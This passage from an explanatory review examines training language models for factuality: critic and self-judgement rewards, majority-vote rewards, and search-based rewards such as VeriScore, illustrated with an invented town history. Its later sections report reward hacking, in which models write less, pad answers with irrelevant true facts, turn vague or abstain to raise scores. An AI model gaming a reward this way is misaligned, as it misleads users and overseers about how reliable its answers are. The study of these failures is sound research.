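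The rate of non-factual answers also varied with the form of the request. It was highest for social media posts, museum labels, speeches and debate arguments, and lowest for fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters. Part of this difference probably comes from the grading. A 280-character post has to leave most things out, and the debate task asked for balanced arguments on both sides, although the judges' instructions required the answer as a whole to favour the factual account. Still, the low rate for fact checks is mildly encouraging for using a model as a critic.

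Limited documentation may also have contributed to the errors. The researchers chose Guinea as a country with limited documentation, and 38% of answers about 50 events there were non-factual, compared with 11% for 75 events in Germany. That would fit the case of an obscure town, but the study didn't test the cause. Iran had the highest rate, 53%, but that came from a single event.

### The limits of a reference account

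Ortu and colleagues say that they don't treat their reference accounts as definitive and that no professional historians took part. Yet the judges' instructions label the factual account "GROUND TRUTH", so a mistake in it can affect the grading. One of the five printed examples is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", while its factual account dates the launch to 1968. The judges were told to overlook specific dates, so this error may not have changed any scores, but it shows that mistakes can get into a reference no specialist has checked.

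"Non-factual" also covers very different failures. In one example, a model was asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, without being told which one. The researchers meant the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded, but the model invented a dam breach that killed hundreds of people. This hallucination has little to do with the Soviet government's own version, which denied the disaster or played it down.

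The scores depend heavily on the judge. The Qwen judge rated 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to neutral requests as non-factual, while the Gemma judge rated 28% as non-factual. For the revisionist requests, the Gemma judge ranked GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini as the least resistant models, though the other two judges ranked them as the most resistant. The majority verdict of the three judges matched the majority of five human raters 86% of the time, but the comparison covered only 30 answers.

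A single reference account is suitable for grading the town's founding year if it takes the year from the charter, but it is much less suitable for grading the railway claim. If the reference credited the railway, a judge would probably mark down a history that credited the sawmill, even if the ledgers and census returns fitted both explanations equally well.

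## Training a model on critique and factuality checks

When an editor checks a finished history, any errors the check misses remain. A developer can also use the check as a *reward*, a score that the generator is trained to increase. Missed errors then matter more, because training pushes the generator towards whatever passes the check, whether or not it is true.

### From filter to reward

In most of this work, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a checker scores each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. To keep the model close to its original behaviour, developers usually add a penalty for change. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the goal as

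maximise E[r(y)] − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the cost of moving. If training reached the best possible solution, the probability of each answer would be

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

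Suppose the generator is less sure of the invented town's founding year than in the earlier examples, and sometimes admits doubt. The table applies the formula with made-up numbers and β = 0.1. The critic shares the generator's false belief that the town was founded in 1834. In the last column, the critic is replaced by a checker that has the town's charter and gives 1 to any answer the charter doesn't contradict.

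| Answer | Before training | Critic's score | After training on the critic | After training on the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Founded in 1834" (false) | 60% | 0.95 | 99.4% | under 0.01% |
| "The founding year is uncertain" | 35% | 0.50 | 0.6% | 87.5% |
| "Founded in 1843" (true) | 5% | 0.05 | 0.001% | 12.5% |

This critic would merely have let the false year through if it had been used as a filter. Using it as a reward removes almost all of the model's uncertainty and makes the right year about 5,000 times rarer.

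A better checker doesn't always solve the problem. If the model gives the wrong year, 1834, 99% of the time and writes four answers per prompt, all four contain 1834 about 96% of the time. A perfect checker would then lower all four scores, but the group's average would fall too, so the model would learn almost nothing about the year. Errors that agreement between samples can't expose are therefore also hard to remove with this kind of training.

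### Rewarding agreement between samples

Some developers reward agreement so that they don't need a checker. The model answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each sample that matches it gets a reward of 1.

This could do real harm when the model is guessing, as with the founder's name. Suppose the model spreads its guesses evenly over fifty surnames and writes ten answers. At least two answers will share a surname by chance about 62% of the time. The shared name earns the reward, which makes it slightly more likely to appear and be rewarded again in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's leading answer towards 1, even when that answer is wrong. Every sample would then name the same man, and the semantic entropy would fall from 2.30 nats to 0. The error, which a reader could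 have spotted while the answers were inconsistent, would have become self-consistent.

The evidence for this loop comes from mathematics, where researchers can compare the majority's answer with the correct one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. *TRUER* (2026) audited the rewards while a small Qwen model trained on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Late in training, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers. The overall accuracy of the rewards still looked high because wrong answers outside the majority correctly earned nothing. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that models trained this way can improve at first and then collapse. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) compares the process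 to a race between the leading answers.

However, majority rewards often help in mathematics, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain why. It examines whether the reward errors across a batch of questions have a shared component. If they don't, wrong votes on different questions may largely cancel out while the useful part of the signal adds up.

This defence seems weaker for history. Practice on one algebra problem can improve the skills needed for another, but learning who founded one town doesn't help a model identify the founder of the next. The wrong votes may also reinforce the same habit. "I don't know" is rewarded only when it is the most common answer, so training on thousands of questions about obscure towns could consistently teach the model to name somebody.

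### When the model is its own judge

No published experiment seems to have trained a generator against a critic known to share one of its factual errors, though the literature is large and one may exist. A direct test would select facts that a model gets wrong in every sample, train it against critics with and without access to the right answers, and count how often it expresses uncertainty before and after training. The closest results come from experiments that train models on their own judgements.

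*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes two such methods as comparisons. One trains Qwen2.5-14B on its own estimate of whether its claims are true. On LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, this raised precision from 0.685 to 0.718. But recall, measured against a target of 64 supported claims, fell from 0.614 to 0.232, and a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 9% of the time. The other, Intuitor, rewards the model's confidence. Applied to a version of the model that had already learned to reason, it raised precision from 0.760 to 0.774 and left recall almost unchanged.

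So a model can become more accurate on average by learning from its own judgements, which fits the earlier evidence that confidence is of some use in predicting truth. These averages don't rule out the harm in the table above. For example, a model's precision could rise if it stopped inventing founders but became more certain of false founding years.

*RLAC* reports a run in which random labels replaced the external validator's verdicts. The share of correct facts in the generator's biographies fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.607. This shows that the validator matters, but random labels are a poor model of a shared false belief. Random errors push the generator in no particular direction, while a critic that has learned the wrong answer 1834 would push it toward 1834 every time.

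Self-judgement is more plausible on open-ended tasks with no right answer. In one system, Qwen3-8B compared its own answers in pairs and also earned a reward for judging consistently. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which another model picks the better of two answers, rose from 52% to 60%. This win rate measures preference, and readers can prefer a false history. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the same model for overall quality, as rated by a language model, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. A fluent history that names a founder may well score higher than one that doesn't.

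### Scoring every claim

Several designs use outside evidence to tie the reward more closely to the facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers mostly at Meta, builds its reward on VeriScore:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of claims that web search results support and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail. W, which is meant to keep the answer relevant, is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

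The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate the most accurate of ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts, then trained it with the reward on 4,000 more. Across six question sets, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. The paper describes a reward for precision, relevance and detail, but its main model was trained with λ, the weight on detail, set to zero, so these gains come from rewarding only precision and relevance.

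This method gets outside information by running a Google search for every claim in every training answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then reads the results. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for this kind of training, but the researchers cut that to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. In the town example, the reward would discourage the answer 1834 if the search found the charter and encourage it if the search found only copies of the misprint.

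### Rewarding only answers without contradictions

Chen and colleagues use a simpler reward:

r = 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the documents, otherwise r = 0

The checker, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with the retrieved passages in one pass, without splitting it into claims. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. In long answers from Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In short answers, where the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

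For outside information, the researchers saved up to ten web pages per prompt before training. They searched for these pages using what they call the "ground-truth response", apparently the chatbot's answer in the original conversation. If that answer contained 1834, the search would favour pages that also give 1834. They dropped any prompt with fewer than three pages, which is reasonable because the checker needs something to compare, but it would remove many obscure towns from the training data.

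The reward also doesn't penalise claims that no page addresses. If no page names the town's founder, an invented name contradicts nothing and gets full credit, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported. But VeriScore's rule discourages true claims that nobody has put online. For a town with few digitised records, the choice between these rules could affect the model's behaviour more than the choice between a binary and a graded score.

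A right answer and an admission of doubt earn the same reward. In the last column of the first table, the doubtful answer is still seven times as common as the right year, as it was before training. Only the penalty for change keeps the model from replacing right answers with doubtful ones.

### Checking only the likeliest error

*RLAC* reduces the number of checks by having a critic choose one claim for the validator. An answer is fully correct only if it passes its hardest check, so the training goal is

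max over generators, min over critics, of E[R(answer, check)]

where R is 1 if the answer passes the critic's proposed check and 0 if it fails.

For biographies, outside information enters only when the validator compares the chosen fact with Wikipedia. *RLAC* trained Qwen3 models on 120 people and tested them on 50 others. With the 8-billion-parameter model and eight-sentence biographies, the average number of incorrect facts fell from 11.97 to 3.03, and the number of correct ones rose from 22.51 to 24.33. FactTune-FS, a method that checked every fact, ended with 3.84 incorrect facts and 25.10 correct ones. These results are too close for a test on 50 people to establish which method is better, but *RLAC* used about 77,000 validator calls and FactTune-FS used about 439,000.

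Without further training, a critic that has learned the wrong founding year, 1834, may never propose checking it, so the validator may never compare it with the charter. Training can correct this. The generator writes ten answers per prompt, and the critic proposes four checks for each. If each proposal has a 2% chance of being about the founding year, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of the 40 will be. The validator would then confirm that the answer is wrong, and the critic would be rewarded for proposing to check the founding year.

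### Checking before reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues avoid searching during reinforcement learning by doing it in advance. They sample eight answers to each question from the original model, extract the claims and compare them with a copy of Wikipedia. They put the supported claims on a checklist for that question. They also use both supported and refuted claims to train a separate model that scores how likely a claim is to be true.

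During reinforcement learning, each checklist item is either consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With C, D and M for these counts, the three main rewards are

recall = C / (C + D + M)

precision = C / (C + D)

truthfulness = average truth score of the answer's claims

The best version weights recall and precision at 1/4 each and truthfulness at 1/2, and adds smaller terms for general quality, length and format. It raised the FActScore of Qwen2.5-14B from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, it raised recall from 0.614 to 0.776 and precision from 0.685 to 0.704. After about 20 hours of preparation, computing the reward took about 2 seconds, compared with nearly 11 for a VeriScore reward.

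The paper describes the reward as "fully external-knowledge-free", which is misleading because the truth scorer, like Goodfire's probes, depends on labels from a search, as does the checklist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward tied to the original model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, and they rely on the Wikipedia labels to limit this.

That protection works only where Wikipedia covers the subject. If an article gives 1843, the truth scorer learns from an example in which 1834 is false. If Wikipedia doesn't mention the founding, the claim enters neither the checklist nor the scorer's training data. And if all eight samples contain 1834, the right year can't reach the checklist, so the method can at best teach the model to leave the year out.

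In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) use outside evidence to create training examples instead of computing a reward. The model reasons before it answers, and VeriScore computes the share of supported claims in each reasoning step. Steps at or above a threshold are labeled "reliable" and the rest "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer using only the reliable steps, and the model learns to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer. On five question sets, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while its recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Because GPT-5 isn't allowed to add information, this method could also remove 1834 from the town history but not replace it with 1843.

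| Method | Information from outside the generator | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Web search on every claim | During reinforcement learning |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to ten web pages per prompt | Saved beforehand, compared with each answer during training |
| *RLAC* | Wikipedia, for the claims the critic selects | During training |
| Li and colleagues | Wikipedia, for claims sampled from the original model | Before reinforcement learning |
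| Luo and colleagues | Web search on each reasoning step, and rewriting by GPT-5 | Before training |
| Majority reward | None | Never |

### Writing less

A model can score better without gaining knowledge, most simply by making fewer claims. An all-or-nothing reward strongly encourages this. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, a one-claim answer passes 90% of the time, a ten-claim answer 35% of the time, and a thirty-claim answer 4% of the time.

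Chen and colleagues measured this by counting claims. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, training reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 but hardly changed the number of correct ones (8.8 to 8.6), so most of the claims the model dropped were false. The outcome depended on β, the penalty for change. In a separate test, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers with β at 0.001 but not at 0.003. The main 8-billion-parameter run used 0.001 without this problem, so a value that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

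*RLAC* shows that choosing a critic by factuality score alone can favor the worse one. A 4-billion-parameter generator reached a FActScore of 0.825 with a frozen critic, slightly above the 0.817 it reached with a trained critic. But with the frozen critic, the generator learned to say less, and its correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8. With the trained critic, they rose to 21.6.

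Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they rewarded truthfulness alone. On LongWiki, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369.

Rewarding precision alone doesn't always shorten answers. When the Meta researchers tried it, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer. This may be partly because their reward, F/(T + 1), includes a 1 in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with a single true claim therefore scores only 0.50, while an answer with ten claims, all true, scores 0.91.

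### Adding true but irrelevant facts

The Meta researchers asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high because nearly everything in it was true.

Two of the five claims in the town history are supported, so the first term of the reward is 2/6, or 0.33. Adding ten true facts about railways in general raises that term to 12/16, or 0.75, without correcting any errors.

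To detect padding, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the averages over their six question sets.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
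| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision produced the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. The relevance bonus largely solved this, although it added only 0.1, less than the railway facts would add in the invented example.

### Being vague

A model can also replace a specific claim with one that is hard to get wrong. "The town dates from the nineteenth century" is true whether the year was 1834 or 1843. Chen and colleagues report that training on a VeriScore reward produced more superficial, general descriptions than training on the binary reward.

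Their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence for brevity. They show side-by-side examples and report that Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward but only to 53.9 with the binary one. AlpacaEval measures general quality, so the fall could equally come from padding. Their version of the VeriScore reward also seems to have had no relevance bonus, which the Meta researchers had found necessary. None of these studies measured how specific the claims were. A binary reward also doesn't remove the incentive to be vague, since a vague claim is harder to contradict than a precise one.

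Vagueness is sometimes the right response to weak evidence. If the only two sources for a founding date disagree, "in the 1830s or 1840s" is a better answer than the year either source gives. A reward that penalised every loss of detail would discourage justified vagueness too.

### Abstaining too often

Because the binary reward gives full credit for "I don't know", a model could earn it by refusing every question. Chen and colleagues tested for this with PopQA, a set of short factual questions. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of them. Their percentages imply that wrong answers fell from about 71 to 27 per 100 questions, and correct answers from about 20 to 18. When the instructions required an answer, accuracy was about the same before training (20.2%) and after (20.6%), so the model hadn't lost the facts.

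That is a good trade for most readers, but refusing whole questions works badly when an answer contains many claims. If a model refuses to write the town history because it can't name the founder, the reader also gets nothing about the mill fire, which the model could have described correctly. When Luo and colleagues tested methods that train models to abstain, Qwen3-8B's F1 on long answers fell from 65.6 to 30.2.

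### How well the gains hold up

Each reward's developers reported large gains, but Luo and colleagues found much smaller gains when they reran two of the methods to compare with their own.

| Reward and model | Precision in the original study | Precision in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and relevance, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% to 68.1% | 62.9% to 63.0% |
| Binary, Qwen3-8B | 38.1% to 62.5% | 60.2% to 62.7% |

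The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different question sets and checkers. The Llama figure in the original study also includes the imitation stage, which alone had raised precision to 55.9%. In the rerun, the same reward raised the Llama model's recall from 67.7% to 80.6%, so training still had a considerable effect. Both studies of the binary reward included biographies. On these, Chen and colleagues reported that precision rose from 23.8% to 54.2%, but in the rerun it fell from 30.7% to 29.6%.

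Luo and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing better, just as the original researchers did in theirs. These rewards seem able to work well, but to depend heavily on the prompts, the penalty for change and when training stops. Chen and colleagues, for example, stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. Their VeriScore run ended 23% down on AlpacaEval, so either they didn't apply the rule to that run or it took effect too late. In both cases, the comparison favours the binary reward.

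Automatic checkers produced nearly all of these results. The Meta researchers used different models for training and evaluation, which guards against a generator that exploits one checker's quirks. But both versions of VeriScore relied on web search, and no human checked the results. As with Goodfire's probes, training could therefore reinforce a widely copied error without the evaluation detecting it.
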